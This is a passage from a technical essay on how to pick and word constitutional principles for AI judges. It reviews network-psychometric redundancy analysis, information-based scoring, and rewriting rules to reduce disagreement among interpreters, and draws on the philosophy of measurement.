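| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The paraphrases lead to different verdicts only on conversation 6, and their correlation is 0.82. A also correlates with C (0.20) and B with D (0.17). The other three correlations are zero. Ten conversations are far too few to estimate a real network, so this example uses the plain correlations as links.

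UVA measures redundancy by weighted topological overlap, which is high when two principles have a strong link to each other and similar links to everything else:

overlap = (shared + direct) / (smaller total + 1 − |direct|)

Here "direct" is the link between the two principles. "Shared" takes each other principle, multiplies its links to the two, and adds up the results. A principle's "total" is the sum of its links, ignoring minus signs. No other principle has links to both A and B, so "shared" is zero, and B has the smaller total (0.983):

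overlap of A and B = 0.816 / (0.983 + 1 − 0.816) ≈ 0.70

By default, the software treats a pair as redundant if its overlap exceeds 0.25, so one of the two must be removed. All other pairs score 0.20 or less.

According to the documentation for EGAnet's *Unique Variable Analysis*, the software automatically compares the highest overlap that each item in a redundant pair has with any item outside the pair, and keeps the item with the lower value. A's highest overlap is 0.20, with the friendliness principle, and B's is 0.17, with the principle about medical advice, so the software keeps B, the clumsy wording.

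If the judge changes one verdict, picking the first response on conversation 6 under the friendliness principle, A's highest overlap falls to 0.10 and B's stays at 0.17. The software then keeps A, even though the wording of A and B and the verdicts they produce are the same as before.

The rule makes sense for a questionnaire, where a designer wants items that don't overlap with the rest. But for three or more redundant items, EGAnet keeps the one with the highest average overlap with the others in the group, so adding a third paraphrase can change which of the first two is kept. Kyrychenko and colleagues don't report how they chose between redundant principles. *Measuring the influence of beliefs in belief networks* (2021) used a different rule, keeping survey items that related to a broader political concept and had more varied answers. None of these rules is based on how clear the wording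 is.

### Many paraphrases can hide each other

Because links are partial correlations, a large group of paraphrases can escape detection. The link between any two of them becomes weak, since the other paraphrases already account for most of what the two have in common. In the simplest case, *m* paraphrases all have the same positive correlation *r* with each other and no links to any other principle. The overlap between any two is then:

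overlap = *r* / (1 + (*m* − 2) × *r*)

When paraphrases have a correlation of 0.9, their overlap is 0.90 for two paraphrases, 0.32 for four and 0.24 for five, which is below the cut-off. The overlap for five or more paraphrases can never exceed 0.25 in this case unless they are exact duplicates. A developer who tests 20 candidate wordings together could therefore find none of them redundant. Testing them two at a time avoids this problem.

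Something like this may have happened in C3AI. Four of the 15 surviving principles ask for the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to one of these groups:

- a non-western audience
- people from a non-western cultural tradition
- people with a non-western education or background
- people from a less industrialized, rich or capitalist nation

The four principles make up more than a quarter of a constitution from which UVA was supposed to remove redundancy. A group of four counts as redundant under the formula only if the correlations exceed 0.5. Kyrychenko and colleagues don't publish the correlations, so it is also possible that the judge treated the four differently.

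### The clusters follow the sources

Kyrychenko and colleagues named the six clusters after their content, but the clusters also match the collections from which the principles came:

| Cluster | Main source of its principles | Survivors among the 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm minimization, reliability and balance | Statements from Anthropic's public consultation | 0 |
| Nuance, respect and general human values | Ten general values from psychology, and descriptions of civil online comments | 7 |
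| Human safety and existential risk | The general principles about the good of humanity | 4 |
| Diverse principles | Questionnaire items about specific values | 3 |
| AI neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity | Anthropic's constitution | 0 |
| Ethics, freedoms and rights | Anthropic's constitution | 0 |

Some of this is natural, because the sources cover different subjects. But subject can't explain why two near-identical principles landed in different clusters. The one from Anthropic's constitution, which favours the response that "presents less of an overall threat to humanity", landed in the cluster about neutrality and caution. The one from the list about the good of humanity, which favours the response that "indicates less of an overall threat to humanity", landed in the cluster about human safety.

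The judge may have reacted to the style of each source. For example, many of the questionnaire items became principles that begin "Choose the response that ensures the user...", and a judge might treat these alike regardless of how they end. Psychologists know that the form of a question can affect the answers, and EGAnet includes a version of EGA that tries to control for such wording effects. It is designed for questionnaires that mix normal and reversed items, such as "I am calm" and "I am tense", so it might help with positively and negatively framed principles, but probably not with a style shared by everything from one source.

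The 14 selected principles would make a strange constitution. None comes from the cluster about ethics, freedoms and rights, which best matched people's choices, and none mentions honesty. One is about supporting the user "in taking risks that make life exciting", and another is about helping the user gain the power to make people do what the user wants. A questionnaire about values needs an item about power because some people want power, and including the item doesn't endorse that desire. When used as a principle, however, the item becomes an instruction to the judge to favour responses that help the user gain power. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a model on these 14 principles.

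Removing an item can also do more harm to a constitution than to a questionnaire. If a designer drops one of ten questionnaire items about anxiety, the other nine still measure anxiety. But a constitution that loses its principle about torture may have no other principle that helps with the student's question about the rack. The 15 principles chosen from Anthropic's 58 don't include the one that "discourages and opposes" torture.

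### With and without human choices

When no human choices are available, Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest filling the matrix with 1 if the judge picks the first response and 0 if it picks the second. They say this change makes no difference to the overall analysis. That is nearly true for their data, and the reason weakens the case for using human choices at all.

Suppose two principles lead the judge to the same response in a conversation. In the version without human choices, both entries are 1 or both are 0. In the version with them, both principles agree with people or both disagree, so the entries still match. The human choice can change both entries but never whether they match, so adding it provides very little outside evidence about which principles belong together. In both versions, the clusters mainly describe how one judge, Llama-3-8B, groups principles.

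The correlations can still change, because they also depend on how many 1s each column contains. If two columns match in a share *m* of conversations and each has a share *p* of 1s, then:

correlation = 1 − (1 − *m*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

If two principles lead the judge to the same response 80 percent of the time, and the judge picks the first response half the time under each, their correlation is 0.60. If the entries instead record whether the judge agrees with people, and it does so 58 percent of the time under both principles, as it did on average in C3AI, the correlation is 0.59. If agreement is 90 percent under both, the correlation drops to −0.11, even though the judge's verdicts are the same.

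When a judge usually agrees with people, the correlation between two principles mostly shows whether they lead the judge to disagree with human choices in the same conversations. Flaws in those choices then affect the clusters. For example, if raters tended to pick padded answers, two unrelated principles that both led the judge to reject padding would look similar. A developer using such a judge should build both matrices and check whether the clusters differ.

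### Scoring principles by information

A different method scores principles by how much information they carry about a model's outputs. Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, introduced a Sufficiency Index for choosing and editing principles before training. They work at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and used nine of its editorial principles, such as presenting a diversity of perspectives. A language model wrote a set of opposites for contrast. The index combines three measurements:

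- **Prediction:** how much easier it becomes for the model to predict a reference answer when the prompt includes a principle, in bits per token.
- **Association:** how much more closely the model's probabilities tie answers to the real principles than to the opposites.
- **Separation:** how often the real principles help prediction more than the opposites do, on a scale from −1 (never) to 1 (always).

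The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the first set of principles scored:

0.6 × 0.123 + 0.3 × 2.42 + 0.1 × (−0.85) ≈ 0.715

After rewriting, the score was:

0.6 × 0.123 + 0.3 × 6.44 + 0.1 × (−0.46) ≈ 1.96

The paper's definition puts the three measurements on a common scale before weighting them, but the published scores match this calculation with the raw values. Association dominates the scores because its raw values are much larger. Prediction has twice association's weight but contributes only 0.07 of the 1.96.

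The score almost tripled when Seneque and colleagues changed only the opposites of the nine ABC principles. The first set of opposites mostly negated the principles, for example by telling the model to yield editorial control to outside interests. The second set described bad practices in new vocabulary, such as letting sponsors approve changes to the text. This made the opposites easier to tell apart from the real principles, but it is not evidence about how to word the principles.

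The researchers then trained the model with each set and compared benchmark scores:

| Test | Untrained baseline | Low index | High index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 38.1% | 24.0% | 50.2% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 13.6% | 23.7% | 20.5% |

They regard this as evidence that the index is useful for choosing principles, although the low-index model did better on the science questions. It is also unclear how the opposites could have affected training, because according to the paper, each training prompt contained one of the nine real principles, and the alternatives used for comparison came from the same nine.

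A developer could use the index to compare wordings by keeping the opposites fixed and rewriting one principle at a time. Even then, a high score would not necessarily mean a better wording, because the association score depends on how easy the principle is to recognise in the answers. "Discourages and opposes" should score high if it leads a model to end every answer about torture with a condemnation. "Not promote or condone" is harder to recognise in a plain description of the rack, so it would probably score lower even if it were an equally good wording.

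### Evidence from outside the matrix

Bootstrap runs test reliability by imitating new samples of conversations, but they all rely on the same judge. If the judge counts only physical injury as "harm", it will do so in all 500 runs, and the clusters can still be perfectly stable. This is a *shared source* problem, since one model supplies every verdict.

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with a judge from another company and with new conversations. Structures found in one population often fail in another. *A network psychometric analysis of maths anxiety factors in Italian psychology students* (2025) reports that a structure based on British data did not fit Italian students, whose answers formed four clusters. Changing the model can also change the results. *What Reaches Expert Review* (2026) used embedding models, which turn text into numbers, to check whether questionnaire items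 written by AI were closest to the traits they were meant to measure. For 35.2 percent of the items from one method, the result depended on the configuration of the embedding model.

Agreement between two models would not show that people see the same structure. To check this, a developer could ask people to apply a few dozen of the principles to the same conversations and compare the clusters. Psychologists already make similar comparisons. *PhDGPT* (2024) applied EGA to a language model's answers to psychological questionnaires and compared the clusters with the questionnaires' own categories, such as depression and anxiety. Another method, AI-GENIE, finds clusters from the text of the items before anyone has answered them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) reports that AI-GENIE predicted three dimensions of musical development,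 consistent with the structure other researchers had found in empirical data. This is better evidence than any number of bootstrap runs, because the prediction could have turned out wrong.

Even if the structure passes these tests, the selected principles may not make a good constitution. Calling them the best because they were selected would be *success by definition*. Kyrychenko and colleagues avoided this by testing a model trained on the 15 principles, and it did well on safety benchmarks. But they did not train models on random sets of 15 principles, which might have done just as well. That comparison would need several sets, because a single one could be unusually good or bad.

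The cut-offs contain a *built-in value choice* because they favour principles with strong and stable links to others. A principle that matters only in rare cases, such as the one about torture, may have weak links because few conversations test it. Before running the analysis, drafters could list the principles that must stay regardless of the network, and let the software prune only the rest.

A developer choosing between two wordings can use the redundancy flag but not the software's choice of which one to keep. Researchers who study people sometimes require more evidence than a single flag. *The Longitudinal Interplay Between Loneliness and Depressive Symptoms During Late Childhood* treated two items as redundant only if their overlap exceeded 0.25 both times the children answered and made sense given what the items meant. A developer could likewise require a flag from two separate sets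 of conversations and ask people whether the wordings mean the same thing. If a pair meets both conditions, the judge probably treats the two wordings much alike in ordinary conversations. The developer can then look for cases, like the question about the rack, where the wordings might still lead to different verdicts.

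## Choosing the wording that judges apply most consistently

Two people can accept the same principle and still disagree about a case, because one applies the words literally and the other asks what the drafters wanted. He et al. treat such disagreement as a problem that better wording can fix. They propose choosing the wording on which reasonable interpreters more often reach the same verdict. A developer needs only a set of interpreters and a collection of cases to apply this criterion, without human choices, benchmarks or trained models.

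### Twelve ways to read a rule

For He and colleagues, an interpretation is reasonable if it relies on the text, has some legal or practical support and contains no contradictions. To simulate a range of such readings, they adapted twelve strategies from *Reading Law*, a guide to interpreting legal texts by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Four of them show how far the readings can diverge:

- Narrow: apply the words as written, without guessing at their purpose.
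- Broad: serve the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from the literal text.
- Omitted case: don't stretch the rule to situations it doesn't address.
- Negative implication: treat any list in the rule as complete.

The soup recipe breaks the original torture rule ("discourage and oppose") on a narrow reading but complies on a broad one.

A single language model, Qwen2.5-32B, played all twelve interpreters. For each case it read the rule, one strategy, the user's message and the response, then answered yes or no. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of interpreters who find that the response complies, then:

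disagreement = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Split among 12 interpreters | Calculation | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6–6 | 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8–4 | 0.39 + 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 9–3 | 0.31 + 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 12–0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

Entropy climbs fastest near unanimity. A single dissenter among twelve already gives 0.41, while going from 8–4 to 6–6 adds only 0.08.

### Rewriting a rule until the readings converge

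The researchers state their objective as a minimax problem, which means making the worst case as good as possible:

choose the rule C that minimises (highest disagreement on any case) + λ × Ω(C)

Ω(C) penalises undesirable text, such as a rule that is very long or far from the original, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Both methods tried for finding a rule minimise average disagreement rather than worst-case disagreement.

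In the prompting method, a smaller Qwen model received the rule and three conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed. It wrote ten revisions, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy on a separate set of cases. The program repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a round lowered the average entropy by less than 0.01.

The other method trained the same small model by reinforcement learning. The model saw only the rule, and the program scored each rewrite by:

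reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance, where the distance is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. He and colleagues applied both methods to the five of their 56 rules on which the twelve readings diverged most. They tested the results on 5,000 held-out conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The table shows the best rewrites that passed a check of their meaning.

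| Subject of the rule | Original: the response must... | Rewritten: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torture, slavery, cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, property | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | respect the right to | contain nothing that violates the right to | 0.317 | 0.051 |
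| Threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits produced these large reductions, which hold on conversations that neither method had used. But a low average doesn't meet the minimax objective. With an average of 0.027, the interpreters could still split 6–6 on as many as 135 of the 5,000 conversations, possibly the ones about torture.

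### What the torture rule lost

Few WildChat conversations are likely to be about torture, so most of the original disagreement probably came from cases like the soup recipe, which strict readers fail and lenient readers pass. Both kinds of reader pass it under "not promote or condone". That is an improvement, since a soup recipe should pass, but the new wording also no longer requires an answer about torture to oppose it. A conditional rule, such as "if the response discusses torture, it must oppose it", would have let the recipe pass and kept that requirement.

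The seven annotators scored each rewrite 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed it significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. The rewrite "Not promote or condone" averaged 0.43. A majority gave it a 1, so its scores were either four 1s, two 0s and one −1, or five 1s and two −1s.

Another rewrite, "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose", averaged 1.00, so all seven annotators found that it kept the meaning. It was not chosen because the researchers picked the rewrite with the lowest entropy among those that a majority accepted, and a higher score for meaning gave no further advantage. The old and new versions of the rule are easy to confuse. In one passage, the paper presents "discourage and oppose" as the new rule and "not promote" as the old one, the reverse of the order in its tables.

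The check did catch gross failures. For example, the prompting method rewrote the rule about long-term risks to require an original "song or rhyme" promoting safe behaviour in every response, presumably because one of its example conversations involved a song. That rewrite averaged −0.86. He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the rules at the end of the process.

### A rule that never applies

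A wording can have low entropy without being useful. The rule "Your response must not be in Etruscan" would have zero entropy, the best possible score, because all twelve interpreters would agree that every response in WildChat complies. Entropy is also the same whether the interpreters agree that everything complies or that everything fails, so a rule that prohibits every soup recipe can score as well as one that permits them all.

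The penalty for edits doesn't rule out such a result. When the researchers trained the rewriter on one rule at a time, it practised on 20 cases, each with an entropy of at least 0.9 under the original wording. Leaving the rule unchanged therefore earned at most:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

The Etruscan rule would score at least 0.80 even if its text had nothing in common with the original. The training didn't produce a rule that empty, but three of the five chosen rewrites came closer to one by turning a positive duty into a prohibition, which most ordinary answers already satisfy.

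A similar trade-off appears in instructions to judges. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave a judge pairs of answers that met the same requirements, and other pairs in which one answer met an additional requirement. With an ordinary prompt, the judge preferred one of two equally good answers 25.8 percent of the time. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but the judge then called more of the unequal pairs ties and recognised the better answer in only 50 percent of them, down from 94 percent. Usami and colleagues therefore test separately for false preferences and for missed differences. A developer comparing wordings could likewise include responses that plainly violate the principle and reject any wording under which the judges let them pass.

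An older method builds this requirement into the score. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) selects the prompt with the highest mutual information between the cases and the model's answers. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) gives the formula, which for a set of interpreters would become:

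mutual information = entropy of all verdicts pooled − average entropy within each case

If the interpreters always agree and half the cases are violations, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The Etruscan rule scores 0 − 0 = 0. A rule on which the interpreters split 6–6 every time also scores 1 − 1 = 0.

This solves the problem of the empty rule but undervalues rules that are rarely violated. If one conversation in 1,000 violates the torture rule, even a perfectly clear wording can score no more than about 0.011. To avoid this, a developer would have to compute the score on cases related to torture. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* also warns that high mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy, although the two were strongly correlated in its tests.

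### Other interpreters, other winners

He and colleagues also measured disagreement among five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, without telling them how to read the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, more than half of the cases had at least one dissenting model. The share was 94 percent for a rule that responses must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and protection against discrimination.

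Which rules look inconsistent depends on the set of interpreters. The equality rule had the highest entropy of any rule with the five models, at 0.81, but was among the most stable rules when one model played the twelve interpreters. The torture rule had the third-highest entropy with the twelve interpreters, but the five models were unanimous on 76 percent of cases. A developer who used the five models to decide which rules to rewrite would have started with the equality rule and might have left the torture rule alone.

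One reason to trust the five models more is that they resemble the variety of judges a developer might use, while the twelve interpreters show how much instructions can change a single model's readings. Another is that a model told to read narrowly may not read as a strict human lawyer would. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested language models on the ordinary meaning of terms in legal texts, found that their judgments changed with the model and the phrasing of the question, and matched human judgments poorly.

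A developer can also reduce disagreement without changing the rule by giving every judge the same strategy for interpreting it. Telling the five models to use negative implication cut disagreement on the equality rule, measured as entropy, from 0.81 to 0.55. No strategy worked best for every rule. The instruction about omitted cases reduced disagreement on a rule about caution from 0.56 to 0.45 but slightly increased it on a rule about human control.

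### When judges agree more and people don't

If judges disagree because a wording is unclear, clarifying it might also bring their ratings closer to people's. Han and Kim (2026) tested this on scoring rubrics in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Their five judges were three Claude models, one OpenAI model and one Google model. An editor model split each rubric into clauses, and the judges applied every clause to a sample of responses. The editor then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human ratings.

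The experiment needed a control because almost any edit might help. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that adding examples and context to a rubric raised agreement between people and models. Han and Kim therefore gave the editor the same instructions and had it rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those it had not selected. The whole experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges.

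Agreement among judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so values in the last column can't be compared across rows.

| Dataset | Judges' agreement, compared with original rubric | Judges' agreement, compared with random edits | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
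| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat (dialogue) | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Only the two gains on SummEval met the standards the researchers set in advance. Editing the contested clauses made the judges agree more, and editing other clauses did not, so disagreement was a good guide to which clauses the judges read differently. The judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change, though the margin of error (−0.037 to +0.021) allows for a small gain or a somewhat larger loss.

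Agreement with people was lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing random ones on all three datasets, by 0.007 to 0.022, but each difference could be chance. On HealthBench, the edited clauses applied to only 15 percent of the test items, so editing them could hardly have changed overall agreement much.

Han and Kim suggest a plausible explanation. An editor without human ratings can see that a clause has two readings but not which one the raters held. Suppose three judges think a plain description of the rack complies with a principle and two think it doesn't. The editor can make the verdict unanimous by writing either reading into the text. If most people hold the other reading, all five judges will agree on the wrong verdict.

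A consistency score counts agreement between judges as a success even when they are both wrong. In one of the study's preliminary checks, a HealthBench criterion required that a response ask the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, although Claude had correctly explained that it should fail.

Judges may also share preferences that people don't have. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* by Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.36 between two judges, 0.36 between two people, and 0.21 between a judge and a person. On whether an answer met verifiable task constraints, judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.42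 and 0.47. Consistency among judges is therefore better evidence for a principle about checkable facts than for one about harm or respect.

#### Removing contested clauses instead

In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that selecting for consistency did bring judges closer to human labels in one case. They scored each rubric item by how often all judges agreed on it and dropped the items below a threshold. On a legal benchmark, agreement between the judges' majority verdict and human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

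This doesn't contradict the result on SummEval, because a developer who drops a contested item doesn't have to decide how to reword it. The remaining items are probably easier for both people and judges. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold removed more than half of the items. That may be acceptable for a rubric with hundreds of items, but a developer who needs a principle about torture can't solve the problem by deleting it. Chen and colleagues describe consistent application as "necessary but not sufficient" for experts to endorse an item. They also give no weight to items that always get the same verdict, which would exclude the Etruscan rule.

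### Choosing the interpreters settles part of the answer

He and colleagues avoid *success by definition* by checking the meaning separately, but their *shared source* problem is more serious. One model served as all twelve interpreters during both the rewriting and the final test, so the new rules may be clear mainly to that model. The small model that wrote the rules belongs to the same family. In the work on rubrics, the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models.

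Deciding which readings are reasonable is the *built-in value choice*. He et al. call their selection of twelve strategies ad hoc and note that ethical or cultural traditions could yield other readings. If the set contained only narrow readers, they might all agree that a plain description of the rack breaks the original rule, and the rule's wording would look perfectly clear. It could look just as clear with only broad readers, who might all agree that the description is allowed.

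Minimising disagreement also assumes that each case ought to have one answer. Kevin Newsom, an American judge, asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that such a question presupposes a single correct meaning. Legislators sometimes leave a term open because they can't foresee every case or can't agree on one meaning. If a program rewrites a principle until all interpreters agree, the people who drafted the principle can no longer leave its terms open for these reasons.

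### What consistency is worth

Predictability still has value of its own, because people can plan around even a rule they dislike as long as its meaning doesn't change from case to case. If two students ask the same question about the rack, one shouldn't get a lecture and the other a refusal because a judge happened to read the principle differently during training. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement, even if its aim is good.

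Judges often apply published rules for AI models inconsistently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the responses. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. Such disagreements can help the Spec's drafters find unclear wording, but they would still have to decide which interpretation they meant.

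Unstable verdicts also make poor training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ambiguous specification gives models inconsistent signals about what to do. The cost is easy to estimate if the errors are random. When a judge reverses a share *e* of its labels at random, the average signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so a developer needs roughly this many times as many comparisons to learn the same preference equally well:

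1 / (1 − 2*e*)²

With 10 percent of labels reversed, you need about 1.6 times as many labels, and with 30 percent reversed, you need more than six times as many. Noise from the judge has the same effect here as unclear wording.

More data can make up for random errors but not for a consistent misreading. If every judge takes "oppose" to require a condemnation the drafters never wanted, each additional comparison reinforces the mistake in the model. It therefore makes sense to first discard any wording that leads judges to the wrong verdicts on hard cases the drafters decided in advance. Among the remaining wordings, lower entropy in the judges' verdicts on new cases about torture is a good reason to prefer one.

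## Deciding when the criteria conflict or cannot separate the candidates

A developer who scores the same wordings by several criteria may find that each criterion favours a different wording. In C3AI, for instance, the kinds of principle that agreed best with human choices were not the kinds that trained models followed best. The scores may also fail to identify a best wording, because equivalent wordings often differ by less than the margin of error.

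When criteria conflict, the developer has to decide which one to trust, again without a known correct answer. Any argument for a criterion depends partly on a view of what the principle should achieve, which is what the developer adopted the criteria to measure. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers have faced similar circularity, and their experience suggests when a circular standard can still justify a choice.

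### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid in a tube. Suppose a maker marks the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the distance between the marks evenly. Thermometers with different liquids will agree at both ends but not in between. NYU's notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, give these readings:

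| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, you would need to know the true temperature, which would require a thermometer you already trusted. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes several attempts to solve it. The physicist Percy Bridgman wanted to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, which would make mercury temperature and water temperature two separate quantities. Tal notes that one problem with this is that every instrument then becomes reliable automatically, which is the same fault as *success by definition*.

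The physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people adopt one as the standard. Scientists still used evidence to choose a standard. In the mid-nineteenth century, they based the temperature scale on the expansion of air after detailed experiments on how well thermometers with different fillings reproduced their results.

Chang describes this history as a series of rounds, each of which kept most of the previous standard and improved part of it. People started with a crude sense of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct it. Scientists could also check one kind of instrument against another. For example, testing whether objects expand when heated looks circular if the thermometer relies on expanding mercury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in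 Science*, the experimenter can avoid the circle by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on thermal expansion.

On this view, a developer can start with a rough criterion, such as agreement with existing human choices, and revise it in light of the results. If the winning wording turns out to favour padded answers, the developer changes how raters record their choices and scores the wordings again. Reproducible verdicts count in a wording's favour, as reproducible readings did for air thermometers, although a rule that almost every answer satisfies, such as a ban on answering in Etruscan, would also produce them.

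The main objection is that better measurement may not settle moral questions the way better thermometers can settle which of two baths is warmer. Tal doubts that repeated rounds can settle what a well-being questionnaire should measure, because the answer depends on ethical considerations as well as stable results. The same doubt applies to a principle about torture, since better measurement of verdicts may never settle whether an assistant should condemn the rack.

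### Validating a test when no criterion is final

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered how to validate a test when psychologists accept no existing measure of the trait as fully adequate. For example, a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity may be no better than the test it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating what the trait should and should not be associated with, then testing many of these predictions.

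They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could equally be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate with peers' ratings of each student's tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Anxiety is then the better explanation, although none of these comparisons would have been enough alone.

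People can come to trust a test more than the measure that first supported it. Psychologists initially valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955, as Cronbach and Meehl describe, if a child scored high but the teachers were dismissive, a psychologist would look for something that had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's schoolwork.

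A developer could similarly write down several predictions before scoring any wording. Suppose the drafters want a principle that forbids endorsing torture but does not require condemning it. Under a good wording, the judge should:

- prefer almost any answer to one that praises torture
- have no preference between a plain description of the rack and the same description with a condemnation
- have no preference between two soup recipes
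- not favour an answer for being longer

A wording that passes all four tests has better support than one that agrees with people slightly more often. A failure is harder to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl warn, when two measures of the same trait unexpectedly disagree, the fault could lie in either measure or in the idea of the trait.

They also say the main limit of their method is that people have to accept largely the same predictions. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it doesn't. Two drafters who disagree about condemning torture would likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same verdicts. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, in practice, few researchers follow the advice from 1955, so nobody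 knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid.

### Adjusting rules and verdicts to each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people accept an inference because it follows the rules of logic, but accept the rules because they lead to inferences people already accept. He grants that this "looks flagrantly circular" but calls the circle virtuous, in a passage quoted in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (Stich, 1988). When a rule and an inference conflict, people give up whichever they are less willing to keep. In his view, the resulting agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs.

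John Rawls applied the idea to moral principles and called the result reflective equilibrium. In the "wide" version he preferred, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields.

Drafters who follow this method can revise either the wording or their intended verdicts. If the wording "discourages and opposes" fails a soup recipe, they change the wording. If their recorded verdict was to forbid the plain description of the rack, but an otherwise convincing wording permits it, they may change the verdict instead.

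Stich objects that bad rules can pass this test. Many gamblers believe that a seven becomes more likely each time the dice fail to show one. They would probably accept both the general rule and the bets that follow from it, even after reflection, but that doesn't justify either. A group of drafters could likewise accept a principle and a set of verdicts that share the same prejudice.

Another objection comes from an experiment cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, in which the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Drafters should therefore each read the candidates in a different random order, then compare conclusions.

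To guard against empty agreement, the philosopher Norman Daniels suggested that a background theory adds support to a principle only if it doesn't rest on the same judgments that the principle was built to fit. This means that a drafter cannot count the cases used to write a wording as evidence for it.

### A rule for independent tests

All these approaches allow a circular standard to justify a choice if some of the evidence could have gone against it. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) offers a practical rule for finding such evidence. The study, from the online retailer Zalando, concerns experiments in which a company shows a change to a random group of customers. The most important results, such as a customer's spending over several years, arrive too slowly to decide a short experiment, so companies use a faster measure, called a proxy.

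Provenzano compared methods for ranking 69 possible proxies using 262 past experiments. Determining which method is best requires the true ranking, but the obvious estimates of it come from the methods themselves. The proposed rule is to accept a definition of the true ranking only if it uses none of the inputs that distinguish the methods being compared.

To satisfy the rule, Provenzano split the customers in each experiment into two random halves, then measured the proxy on one half and the company's real goal on the other. If one half has unusually keen shoppers, that affects only one of the two measurements. When the same customers supplied both, the usual method's score rose from 0.249 to 0.562, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Using the same customers twice would have produced an apparent gain for every proxy even if none of the 262 changes had affected anything.

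#### What the rule means for wordings

The inputs that distinguish wordings are whatever the developer used to write or select them. Suppose one wording comes from a drafter, another from a search for agreement with a group of raters, and another from rewriting a rule until a panel of judges agreed on it. Most of the convenient tests then favour one of them:

| Test | Wording with an unfair advantage | Admissible? |
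| --- | --- | --- |
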